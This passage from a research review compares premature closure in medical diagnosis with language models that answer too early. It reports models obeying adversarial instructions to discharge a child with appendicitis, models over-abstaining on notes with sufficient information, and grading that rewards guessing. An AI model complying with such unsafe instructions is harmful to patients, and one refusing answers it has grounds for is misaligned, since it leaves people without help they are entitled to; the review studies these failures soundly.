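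Braun and colleagues suggest that the earlier review of 100 errors may have missed knowledge gaps because records reveal less about what a doctor knew. Another plausible explanation is that experts make different mistakes from students. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, where practising physicians explained their own diagnoses, premature closure was again among the most common causes. Each error in that study had only one label, although the paper acknowledges that a doctor may close early because they can't interpret a scan.

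### A misleading detail, early or late

Researchers can avoid hindsight by choosing beforehand which patients' stories will mislead. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) studied how a misleading detail affects readers. It might make them settle on the wrong disease and pay less attention to the rest of the story, in which case they should finish sooner. Or it might make them weigh two diseases against each other, which should take longer.

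Fifty-eight fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates diagnosed 12 vignettes based on real patients. Each vignette had three versions: one without a distracting detail, one with the detail at the beginning, and one with it at the end. Each student saw four cases in each version and no case twice. The history, physical examination and laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the computer recorded how long the student spent on each.

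One case describes a 45-year-old lawyer with pain in the upper abdomen. He drinks heavily, and he has spider-shaped blood vessels on his chest, an enlarged and irregular liver, swollen ankles and shrunken testicles. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. He also had surgery for prostate cancer five years ago, and nobody has recently checked whether it has come back. This history is the distractor, and a student who follows it answers "recurrent prostate cancer".

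The table gives the results. Accuracy is an average score that includes half marks for partly correct answers.

| Distracting detail | Accuracy | Diagnoses that followed the distractor | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 13% | 0.49 s |
| At the end | 17% | 30% | 0.46 s |
| At the beginning | 11% | 33% | 0.44 s |

In both positions, the detail significantly lowered accuracy and more than doubled the number of diagnoses that followed the distractor. Students also read significantly faster when it came at the beginning, taking about 87 seconds instead of 98 for a 200-word case. When it came at the end, reading time did not differ significantly from the version without it. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that they observed premature closure directly, whereas earlier researchers had only inferred it.

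The strongest support for this comes from the physical examination screen, where students who saw an early distractor spent 16% less time per word. The time for the whole case is harder to interpret because adding a detail changes the text, and a sentence about an old operation may be quicker to read than a list of findings. In the cirrhosis case, the distractor is in the history, so students who saw it early should have read the same description of the examination as those who never saw it.

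The evidence for a difference between early and late distractors is much weaker. The difference in accuracy between 11% and 17% was not statistically significant. Reading time with a late distractor was exactly halfway between the other two, and the researchers report no direct comparison of early with late. A significant difference and a nonsignificant one may still be about the same size. The experiment therefore shows that an early distractor speeds up reading, but not that a late one has no such effect.

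The instructions probably mattered too. Students were told to imagine a busy emergency room with very little time left, and to work as quickly as possible without compromising accuracy. They were also told that "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have amplified the effect. Unlike doctors, the students also could not choose when to stop gathering information. Every screen was part of the case, and they could control only how quickly they went through it.

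They also knew rather little, since they scored 27% without any distractor. Reading a list of liver enzymes carefully is of little use to someone who can't interpret it.

### Would a correct Bayesian be misled too?

Geoff Norman, who has studied doctors' reasoning for decades, raised a more basic objection in an August commentary, *The stories the data can tell* (Norman, 2026). The researchers know that the prostate cancer is a distractor, but to the student it is a relevant clinical fact, and changing an estimate in response to evidence isn't a bias. Norman points out that a program that applied Bayes' rule perfectly would also raise the probability of recurrent cancer on learning of the earlier prostate cancer. He reports confirming this with an AI model of Bayesian diagnosis on the cirrhosis case.

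How far this explains the results depends on the strength of the other evidence. Students earned marks for naming the right disease, not for estimating its probability. Suppose that, without the distractor, a student gives cirrhosis 50%, recurrent cancer 20% and everything else 30%, and that a history of prostate cancer is four times as likely with recurrent cancer as with any other diagnosis. Adding the history lowers cirrhosis to 31%, raises recurrent cancer to 50% and lowers everything else to 19%, so the student now names the wrong disease despite updating correctly.

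A reader who knows what the spider-shaped vessels and the irregular liver mean might instead start with 85% for cirrhosis, 5% for recurrent cancer and 10% for everything else. The same detail changes these to 74%, 17% and 9%. Recurrent cancer has become more than three times as likely, as Norman says it should, but the reader still correctly diagnoses cirrhosis. So the objection explains a large fall in accuracy only among people with a weak grasp of the decisive findings, such as these students. This agrees with Al Essa and colleagues' own proposal that lack of knowledge makes people susceptible to misleading details.

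Norman's account also fits the similar accuracy in the early and late versions, because a Bayesian calculation gives the same answer in either order. But it does not explain why students spent less time reading the physical examination. His imagined program uses all the data every time, and students who did the same would have had no reason to read that section faster.

One could extend the argument by treating reading time as limited, as the instructions to hurry did. Someone who already has a convincing diagnosis then gains less from reading closely, just as a doctor with a positive troponin result gains little from a second test. Whether the students were wrong to speed up would depend on how often the remaining findings overturn a first impression in such cases. These vignettes were designed so that they did, but the students could not have known this.

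Other experiments have also found that misleading information doesn't always shorten thinking. *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of 19 residents as they read 12 cases without a time limit, each with a diagnosis supposedly suggested by a colleague. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 57% to 20%. Yet residents who made an incorrect diagnosis after a wrong suggestion took 71 seconds on average, about as long as those given a correct suggestion.

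Residents who rejected a bad suggestion and found the right diagnosis took longer, at 86 seconds. They spent 6.3 seconds looking at the findings that pointed to the correct disease, compared with 3.9 seconds for those whom the suggestion misled. The figures are rough because only 22 diagnoses fall into this group. Spotting the problem could also have led to the extra time rather than resulted from it, since a resident has to recognise an important finding before deciding to look at it again. The residents' confidence did not indicate their accuracy, as it was 64% to 67% whether they were right or wrong.

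In a third experiment, misleading information even slowed doctors down slightly. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) showed 62 Dutch residents a set of cases and then gave them new ones, some of which resembled diseases from the first set but had other causes. This can produce availability bias, in which a recently seen disease comes to mind too easily. The residents took 79 seconds over the cases that resembled an earlier disease and 76 seconds over the others.

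The three groups differed in training, the kind of misleading information they received, and how strongly the instructions emphasized speed. Hurried beginners may well read faster after an early false clue. But faster reading is not a general sign of premature closure, because the residents who accepted a colleague's wrong diagnosis did not read any faster.

### Training against bias or teaching look-alike diseases

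Teaching doctors to recognise premature closure should help if it is a fault in how they think. Ginsburg (2025) makes this case in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, which presents a lecture for new emergency residents. He attributes medical errors largely to thinking rather than missing knowledge, and describes the research on debiasing training as mixed but tending to show a benefit across various measures. Norman, however, sees little evidence that learning to recognise particular biases reduces diagnostic errors.

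Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Doctors may enjoy a course, learn the names of the biases and feel that they think more carefully, without diagnosing any better. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) found this split in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, which tested a checklist called SLOW. The checklist prompts doctors to consider whether they are sure, what is lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. Doctors who thought aloud while using it liked it, and the researchers judged that the doctors' plans became safer.

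In the randomised trial, however, participants who used the SLOW checklist solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten, while those without it solved 3.1. Those using the checklist did not take significantly longer. About three quarters of the recruits dropped out, leaving fewer than half of the planned 168 participants. Even so, the 95% confidence interval extends only to a gain of 0.45 cases. The trial therefore can't exclude a small benefit, but it is evidence against the gain of about one case that the researchers had hoped for.

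The evidence that teaching people about biases improves diagnosis is weak overall. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors made fewer mistakes in diagnosing bipolar disorder in children. The trial's vignettes tested for specific cognitive errors, so the training may have prepared participants for the test more than for their patients. The same review reports that Sherbino found no reduction in errors when medical students learned similar strategies.

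The other approach is to teach doctors which findings separate diseases that look alike. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020), 91 residents at eight Brazilian hospitals spent two hours on such an exercise. Half worked on diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea and half on diseases that cause jaundice. For each case, they listed the findings for and against several diagnoses, marked the findings that distinguished one diagnosis from another, and compared their lists with experts' tables.

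A week later, the researchers showed each resident a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis. They then tested all the residents on six new cases that resembled one of these two diseases but had different causes. On cases that resembled the disease they had just seen, residents who had studied the relevant group of diseases scored 0.40 out of 1, while those who had studied the other group scored 0.24.

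This design separates knowledge from careful thinking unusually well. Both groups had practised comparing diagnoses in the same way and differed only in their specific knowledge, so a general habit of considering alternatives should have helped them equally. The relevant training made less difference on cases without a misleading predecessor, where residents scored 0.41 with it and 0.36 without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the exercise protected residents specifically against a misleading case or made them somewhat better at diagnosing these diseases in general.

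The Dutch experiment with 62 residents also suggests that specific knowledge helps. After the cases, Mamede and colleagues tested how well each resident could recognise the findings that distinguish the diseases, allowing at most two seconds per finding. The better-informed half gave the misleading diagnosis an average of 0.35 times in four susceptible cases, compared with 0.97 times for the other half. Both halves spent almost the same time per case, so the better-informed residents did not do better by thinking longer. However, the residents were not randomly assigned to the two halves, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways.

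A lack of knowledge can't fully explain premature closure. In Prakash's simulated emergencies, all the junior doctors knew how the conditions present, yet the reviewers still saw premature closure in most sessions. O'Sullivan and Schofield wrote cases that required no advanced medical knowledge, and experienced doctors made the same errors as students. In a case meant to test whether people consider how common a disease is, 73 of 74 participants answered incorrectly. Knowing more about particular diseases would not have helped them, and the checklist did not help either.

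The two approaches also overlap in practice. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* recommends making doctors list alternative diagnoses before they commit to one, and describes this as promising against anchoring. But a doctor can list only diseases she knows, and the list helps her only if she also knows which finding would separate them. With the man who has chest discomfort, a reminder to consider the worst case may make her think of a heart attack. But she will see that she should wait for a troponin result before deciding only if she also knows roughly how much that result would change the odds.

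Of the two approaches, teaching look-alike diseases has better support so far, but it is slow. The Brazilian exercise took two hours to cover one group of diseases, and the researchers expected any protection to apply only to that group and to need renewing. They tested the exercise's effect a week later, on written cases that already contained all the findings needed for the diagnosis. Neither approach has yet been shown to make doctors order a decisive test they would otherwise have skipped.

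## Language models that answer before they know enough

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five language models for the same fault. They define premature closure in a model as committing to an answer or to advice when the available information doesn't support a safe response. The tests used exam questions, health conversations, and adversarial queries that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table gives the percentage of responses they counted as premature, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a safety prompt.

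| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, right option removed | 81 → 65 | 78 → 53 | 55 → 48 | 64 → 42 | 75 → 29 |
| AfriMed-QA, right option removed | 82 → 66 | 74 → 48 | 53 → 45 | 68 → 47 | 73 → 34 |
| HealthBench conversations | 25 → 19 | 45 → 38 | 34 → 28 | 21 → 16 | 24 → 16 |
| Adversarial queries | 59 → 51 | 91 → 82 | 77 → 62 | 74 → 54 | 90 → 76 |

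### Exam questions with no right answer

For the exam part, the researchers took 500 MedQA questions and deleted the correct option from half of them, which left four wrong ones. They shuffled the altered questions in with the intact ones without telling the models which were which. A model could choose an option or abstain if the information did not support an answer. The researchers did the same with 490 questions from AfriMed-QA, a collection from more than 60 African medical schools.

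On both sets, the models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time on average. The safety prompt required them to abstain unless they were highly confident, and included the statement that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". With this prompt, the average fell to about 48%, and four of the models lost only about one percentage point of accuracy on the intact questions. Grok 3 improved the most on the altered questions but lost more accuracy on the intact ones.

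Deleting the correct option from a question doesn't remove any facts about the patient, though. Without "heart attack" as an option, the sample question about the 58-year-old man still includes his raised troponin. The diagnosis is as clear as before, and the right response is to say that none of the options is correct. A model that picks acid reflux has made a bad mistake, but it hasn't stopped too early in the sense defined in the last section, because no further question or test could have helped.

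Some of the wrong choices probably come from missing knowledge. A model can't notice that the right answer is absent unless it can come up with that answer, and the earlier experiment with hidden options suggests that models often can't. Other wrong choices may come from the wording of exam questions. "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" has an answer for any list of options, and when a question is about the best next step in treatment, the second-best step may be medically reasonable if the best one isn't listed. The models were explicitly allowed to decline, so the wording can't explain all of the errors.

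### Patients who leave something out

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, comes closer to a real shortage of facts. Handler and colleagues selected 861 of its conversations. Physicians had judged that 361 of these lacked important context, with 181 being low risk and 180 possibly urgent. Another 250 called for a hedged answer. The last 250 contained enough information, so answering them directly didn't count as a failure.

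The models failed on an average of 30% of the 861 conversations, but that figure depends heavily on the mix of conversations. It would be about 42% without the 250 conversations where a direct answer was appropriate. The low-risk conversations with missing context make up a fifth of the set but produced more than half of the failures. The failure rate on these averaged 81%, ranging from 73% for GPT-5.4 to 96% for DeepSeek R1. The average was 19% on the possibly urgent ones.

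Handler and colleagues conclude that models react to signs of danger but not to missing context. That may be true, but the two failure rates measure different behaviour. A model failed a low-risk conversation if it answered without asking for clarification, and an urgent one if it gave advice without directing the patient to appropriate care. A model that told every urgent patient to go to hospital and never asked a question would do very well on the urgent conversations and fail all the low-risk ones.

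The prompts also matter. The ordinary prompt asked for "a clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response", which does little to encourage a model to reply with a question. The safety prompt told models to recommend immediate care where the situation might be urgent and to express uncertainty when they lacked information, but it did not tell them to ask for that information. The safety prompt lowered the overall failure rate by only 4 to 8 points.

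It is also debatable whether some of the failures are premature closure. In the researchers' example, a patient describes recurrent hand tremors and gives little context. Grok 3 responded with a detailed differential diagnosis and some interim advice, then recommended follow-up care. With the safety prompt, it briefly mentioned possible causes and emphasized seeing a health professional, and its score on the physicians' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75. The second answer may well be better for a patient. But the study of 100 diagnostic errors defined premature closure as no longer considering reasonable alternatives, and a detailed differential diagnosis is a list of alternatives. The first answer's flaw was that it included no question about, say, the patient's medicines, and from the researchers' description, the second included none either.

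The 191 adversarial queries, where the average failure rate was 78%, mostly seem to test whether models obey dangerous instructions rather than whether they answer too early. One describes a five-year-old with three days of sharp pain in the lower right of the abdomen, fever, nausea and several positive signs of appendicitis, then instructs the model to write discharge notes with oral antibiotics and a check-up the next morning. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied under both prompts, and models sometimes named appendicitis as the leading diagnosis in the discharge notes themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused. The query included plenty of information to justify calling a surgeon. Obeying such an instruction is arguably worse than answering too early, and it needs a different remedy.

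Handler and colleagues argue that failures in every format point to one broad tendency to answer. If so, a model that is especially prone to it in one format should be prone to it in the others. Across the five models, failure rates on the two exam sets are closely correlated (0.96, calculated from the table), but the MedQA rates have almost no correlation with the HealthBench rates (0.07) or the adversarial rates (−0.01). Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five on the exam questions and the best on the adversarial queries. Five models are too few to be conclusive, but these results give no evidence that a multiple-choice test of abstention predicts how a model will respond to a patient's message.

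GPT-5.4 labelled the HealthBench and adversarial responses, although it was also one of the five models tested and had the lowest HealthBench rate. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the same responses as a check, and the two judges agreed fairly well (0.685 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). No doctors replied to the same messages, so it isn't known how often they would have asked for more information.

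### Stopping points chosen by psychiatrists

Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, compared models with specialists on when to stop gathering information and make a diagnosis. Their benchmark, Safe-Psych, has 1,048 real notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania, translated into English. Each note has up to five sections, in this order: presenting symptoms, psychiatric history, psychiatric examination, psychological examination and other relevant diagnoses. Two psychiatrists read every note, decided whether it supported a diagnosis and, if it did, marked the earliest section at which the information was sufficient. A senior psychiatrist settled disagreements about sufficiency and diagnosis.

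In the sequential form of Safe-Psych, the model sees the symptoms first. If it makes a diagnosis, the case ends. If it asks for specific information, it receives the next section of the case, regardless of what it requested. Safe-Psych therefore measures when a model stops, but not whether its questions were good.

When the researchers requested a diagnosis at each step, the vast majority of diagnoses came before the psychiatrists' stopping point. When shown only the symptoms of patients who needed further assessment, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for more information in more than half of cases, GPT-5.4 in about a quarter, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than a tenth. But a model that has been told to give a diagnosis is following its instructions when it gives one, even if the prompt mentions that more information may arrive.

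In a fairer version of the test, the researchers told models to diagnose only when they had sufficient evidence, and otherwise to ask for more information or, at the end, abstain. The models made far fewer premature diagnoses and more timely ones, but they failed to diagnose many patients whose notes contained enough information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, run with different amounts of reasoning, diagnosed only 19% to 24% of the cases with insufficient information, but it also failed to diagnose about 71% of those with sufficient information.

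The same trade-off appeared when models received the whole note at once and were allowed to abstain. The table shows the four models with five runs each.

| Model | Diagnosed despite insufficient information (%) | Abstained despite sufficient information (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Med42-v2-8B | 92 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 14 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 69 | 21 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 24 | 58 |

An agent that diagnosed a random 70% of patients without reading their notes would get 70% and 30% in these columns. GPT-5.4 did better, but not by much. The two error rates average between 41% and 48% for each of the four models, compared with 50% for random choices. The models differ greatly in how readily they diagnose, but very little in how well they distinguish sufficient notes from insufficient ones.

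The psychiatrists also found this hard. Both judged the information sufficient in 81% of cases and insufficient in 9%, and they disagreed about the other 10%. If the disagreements split evenly, each psychiatrist would have diagnosed about 36% of the patients whose notes the other called insufficient, and declined to diagnose about 6% of the rest. These two error rates average 21%, about half the models' figure. The comparison is rough because the models were scored against the settled labels and only about 95 cases count as insufficient. Still, it suggests that there is a real gap between the models and the psychiatrists, and that no model could be expected to have an error rate near zero.

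On-time diagnoses were more accurate than premature ones. The psychiatrists had read the whole note before choosing a stopping point, which can make early information seem more conclusive than it would have at the time. Presacan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benchmark rather lenient about early diagnosis.

### When guessing pays

One proposed reason that language models answer too early is the way people grade them. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) cites *Why language models hallucinate* (Adam Kalai and colleagues, 2025) for the idea that marking answers simply as right or wrong rewards guessing.

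Suppose a correct answer earns one mark and a wrong or missing answer earns zero. A model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* marks on average by answering and nothing by abstaining, so it should always answer. On MedQA's 1,273 test questions, a model that has no idea about 100 of them and guesses at random among four options will gain about 25 marks, or two percentage points, which is four times the standard error of a score near the top. A developer who wants to top the leaderboard therefore has good reason not to let the model abstain.

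Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* marks. The average gain from answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With a penalty of a third of a mark, answering pays above 25% confidence, so a blind guess among four options gains nothing. With a penalty of one mark the threshold is 50%, with three marks it is 75%, and with nine marks it is 90%.

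The right penalty depends on what the answer is for. In medicine, withholding judgement is not always safer than guessing, because doing nothing can also cause harm. With the losses assumed earlier for the man with chest discomfort (50 for missing a heart attack and 5 for treating him needlessly), a doctor who could order no further tests should treat him if the probability of a heart attack is above 9%.

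Some benchmarks do penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has a net score that adds a mark for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores refusals. The firm also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct, including partial answers and refusals.

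Current models differ widely on this measure. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Strong models can have low rates too, as Carbon took first place on the firm's overall index in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

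The scoring rule can decide which model looks best. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 46, so it must get about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and an 11% rate, so it must get about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 leads by nine points if errors carry no penalty, but Carbon leads if each error loses more than about half a mark.

These rates don't measure premature closure directly, because a factual question is complete and any gap is in the model's memory. A model could be good at detecting that it can't recall a date and still miss that a patient never mentioned his medicines. The models with low rates would be good candidates for a test like Safe-Psych, which so far covers only older models.

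### Training an agent to leave a case open

If rewards cause models to answer early, changing the rewards should change that behavior. Bi and colleagues tested this on accident and fault investigations, where the official report often ends without identifying a cause. Their dataset, Nautil, has 731 cases from transport, chemical-safety and vehicle-defect investigations and from computer servers. The agent gets a short brief, a few opening records and a list of titles for the remaining evidence, typically about a hundred items. It can request up to 12 items per round for up to 15 rounds. It then either closes the case by naming a cause or leaves it open and names what is missing.

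Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the right cause in 84% of the 64 main test cases. It also closed 17 of the 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. In one of these, a small aeroplane failed to climb and hit some trees. A later check found a weak cylinder, but the check was unsupervised and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Gemini attributed the accident to reduced engine power, wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined, and closed the case. Its answer was quite close to the official finding, so some of the 17 errors may reflect disagreement about how detailed an explanation has to be.

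The researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, in two stages. It first learned from 545 example investigations that GPT-6 Sol had written with access to the official reports or, for the server cases, to another system's diagnosis. It then practised on the training cases, where a program gave it +1 for correctly deciding whether to close a case or leave it open and −1 for deciding wrongly, with small deductions for formatting errors and for taking more than six rounds.

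In another test, the researchers took the 23 solvable cases and removed the evidence the conclusion depended on. As a control, they removed the same number of other items. An agent that follows the evidence should close far fewer cases when the key evidence is missing than in the control. This tests premature closure better than deleting an answer option does, because it removes the evidence itself. The table gives percentages of cases.

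| Model | Closed solvable cases | Left undetermined cases open | Closed, other evidence removed | Closed, key evidence removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81.2 | 18.7 | 92.8 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 58.5 | 100.0 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after examples | 44.9 | 93.5 | 52.2 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after examples and practice | 81.2 | 85.4 | 76.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78.3 | 85.4 | 82.6 | 34.8 |

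The untrained model and Gemini still closed nearly every case after the evidence needed for a conclusion was gone. The examples changed that, but they also made the small model leave more than half of the solvable cases open. In one of these, an engine lost power after the pilot switched to the left fuel tank, because someone had left an unguarded valve in the wrong position. The small model misread the valve test and declined to name a cause. When it left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, while Gemini always did.

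Practice restored most of the lost closures but weakened the link to the evidence. The gap between the last two columns shrank from 26 points to 16, and the share of answers that addressed an alternative explanation fell from 38% to 17%. Investigations also became shorter, averaging 4.6 rounds after practice, compared with 5.4 before training and 5.5 after the examples.

The first two columns make the final model look somewhat better than it is. Most of the aviation and vehicle-defect investigations from two US agencies end undetermined, while most reports from the other transport and safety boards name a cause. Guessing from the investigating body alone, without any evidence from the case, would score 78.3% and 87.8% in those columns. The evidence-removal test avoids this problem, but it has only 23 cases, so its margins of error are wide.

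The strongest evidence that rewards matter comes from three training runs that began from the same model and differed only in the reward. When rewarded only for a correct decision, the model closed 81% of the solvable cases. When the reward also always included another model's scores for the quality of each answer, it closed 17%. When those scores counted only after a correct decision, it closed 57%. The reward can therefore make a model more or less likely to answer, but this doesn't show that exam-style grading made today's commercial models so ready to answer.

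The training also did not clearly carry over to medicine. Of 20 medical cases, eight were solvable and 12 were undetermined. The model trained on examples left 92% of the undetermined cases open but settled on an answer in only a quarter of the solvable ones. The untrained model had done roughly the reverse. Within medicine and the other unfamiliar fields, Bi and colleagues found no model clearly better than chance at telling solvable cases from undetermined ones.

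### Comparing models with doctors

The comparison with human premature closure works best for cases like the patient with the tremor or the investigations with evidence removed. In these cases, the agent commits to an answer without information that would help, like a doctor who sends a patient home without a troponin test. Ability alone doesn't prevent this in doctors or models. The junior doctors in the simulated emergencies knew how the conditions present and still settled on a diagnosis too early, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was good at finding causes but closed cases that investigators had left open.

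Models may answer too early for quite different reasons than medical students do. Students who saw a misleading detail early in a case read the rest faster, which suggests that they paid less attention once they had a hypothesis. A model receives a patient's message all at once, and none of these experiments shows that it formed an early hypothesis and then neglected the rest. Researchers could test for this by putting a misleading detail early or late in an interactive case and counting the questions the model asks afterwards.

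Models also respond to instructions far more than doctors seem to. One added rule lowered Grok 3's rate of wrong choices on the altered MedQA questions from 75% to 29%, while the SLOW checklist did not detectably improve doctors' diagnoses. The two studies measured different outcomes, though, since the checklist trial counted correct diagnoses, not abstentions. A model told to be careful may answer less often, as Safe-Psych showed, but a doctor seeing a patient usually doesn't have that option.

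Finally, the search for a cause usually stops when a doctor discharges a patient, but it can continue after a chatbot answers. A patient who receives a list of possible causes and some interim advice can write back with the missing details, if he realises they are missing.

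## How errors build up over many steps

An agent answering a patient's messages can correct an earlier mistake when the patient sends more details, but it can also make a new one. The simplest model of a long task assumes that the agent gets each of *n* steps right independently with probability *p*, and that a single mistake makes the whole task fail. The probability of success is then *p*<sup>n</sup>. Under this model, an agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete 36% of 20-step tasks, and one that gets 99% right would complete 82%.

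Fixing mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. If an agent that is 95% accurate per step catches and fixes half its mistakes before they do harm, its effective accuracy rises to 97.5% per step, and it completes 60% of 20-step tasks.

| Success per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 8% | 27 |
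| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Going from 99% to 99.9% on a static benchmark is a gain of less than one point, which researchers might not even notice on MedQA. But in this model, the better agent can manage tasks ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that benchmarks made of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

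Real tasks don't quite fit the model's assumptions that all steps are equally hard, that they are independent, and that every unrepaired mistake is fatal. For example, the engineer with the broken online shop can still succeed after a needless disk check, but not after a restart that erases her only evidence.

A simulated attack on a small company network offers a test of the assumption that every step has the same chance of success. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, divided the attack into 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A constant success rate of 96.3% per step would also give 3 in 10, with an average of 18 steps, which is fairly close to the actual result. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. At a constant rate, it should have finished about a fifth of its attempts, but it finished none of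 ten. This could be bad luck, since a constant rate would produce no completions in ten attempts about 9% of the time, or a few hard steps may have stopped it repeatedly.

### Situations the test never contained

An agent's mistakes change what it sees next, whereas a wrong answer on a static test has no effect on later questions. For example, a doctor who wrongly suspects a knee problem and orders an MRI then has to reason from a record with a knee scan but no result for troponin, a marker of heart damage. A writer of exam vignettes would not produce such a record.

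In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed how errors build up when a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded decisions. Suppose the program makes a mistake in a fraction *ε* of the situations that the expert meets. If it met only those situations, it would make *εT* mistakes on average in a task of *T* steps. But its first mistake may lead to a situation that the expert never met and its training didn't cover. In the worst case, it then gets every later step wrong.

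The probability that the first mistake has happened by step *t* is at most *tε*. Adding this up over all the steps gives an average of at most

*ε*(1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2

mistakes, which grows with the square of the task's length. With *ε* at 1%, the program would make 0.2 mistakes over 20 steps if it stayed in familiar situations, but could make up to 2.1 if it didn't. Over 40 steps, the figures are 0.4 and 8.2.

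This is an upper limit, and many real tasks allow a program to recover from mistakes. A car that drifts towards the edge of the road can still steer back if the program has learned how. Ross and Bagnell trained the program over several rounds of interaction, so that it would get into difficult situations during training and learn how to respond. Under the right conditions, the number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the task's length. Developers of language models now also train agents by letting them practise, as Bi and colleagues did with accident investigations, so the quadratic limit does not predict how today's agents will perform. It does explain why a score on expert-made cases can be such a poor guide to what an agent will do after its first mistake.

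### Split instructions and earlier mistakes

Language models can go wrong over several turns of conversation even when they use no tools. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Philippe Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across six kinds of task, the models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the full instruction at once.

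The models' best attempts got only slightly worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task grew a lot. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early and then relied on it too heavily, which resembles both premature closure and anchoring.

Laban and colleagues acknowledge that revealing one piece at a time can seem unrealistic and adversarial, so they split 31 of the instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. Both models in this experiment became much less reliable even with only two pieces. The researchers conclude that models become less reliable in any underspecified conversation of two or more turns, but two models and 31 instructions are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

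The emergency cases described earlier are also a counterexample, since most models did better on them when evidence came in steps. But new evidence never changed the question in those cases, whereas in a split coding task, a later piece can change what the program is supposed to do. A model that has already written the program then has to undo its work.

Sinha and colleagues studied whether mistakes lead to more mistakes. To measure execution alone, they gave models both the plan and the knowledge they needed, so the models only had to look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total. Models became more likely to make a mistake when the conversation contained their own earlier mistakes, and the length of the conversation alone didn't explain this. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

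Suppose, as an invented example of self-conditioning, that an agent has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step until its first mistake, and a 5% chance at each step after that. Over 100 steps it will make 2.5 mistakes on average, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed at 1%. Over 200 steps it will average 6.5, compared with 2. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies the average number of mistakes by about 2.7, whereas linear growth would multiply it by 2 and quadratic growth by 4.

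Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but letting models reason before answering reduced the effect and let them carry out much longer tasks in a single turn. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for many models of 2025. Zeng and Zhang's intensive-care results suggest that something similar still happens in small models.

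### Doing the same task eight times

A business that uses an agent for customer service needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (2024) measures this with simulated customers who make requests such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. The agent has to follow the company's rules and use its software, which contains 1,000 retail orders and 2,000 airline reservations. The main score is the average success rate. A second score, pass^*k*, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks.

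If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

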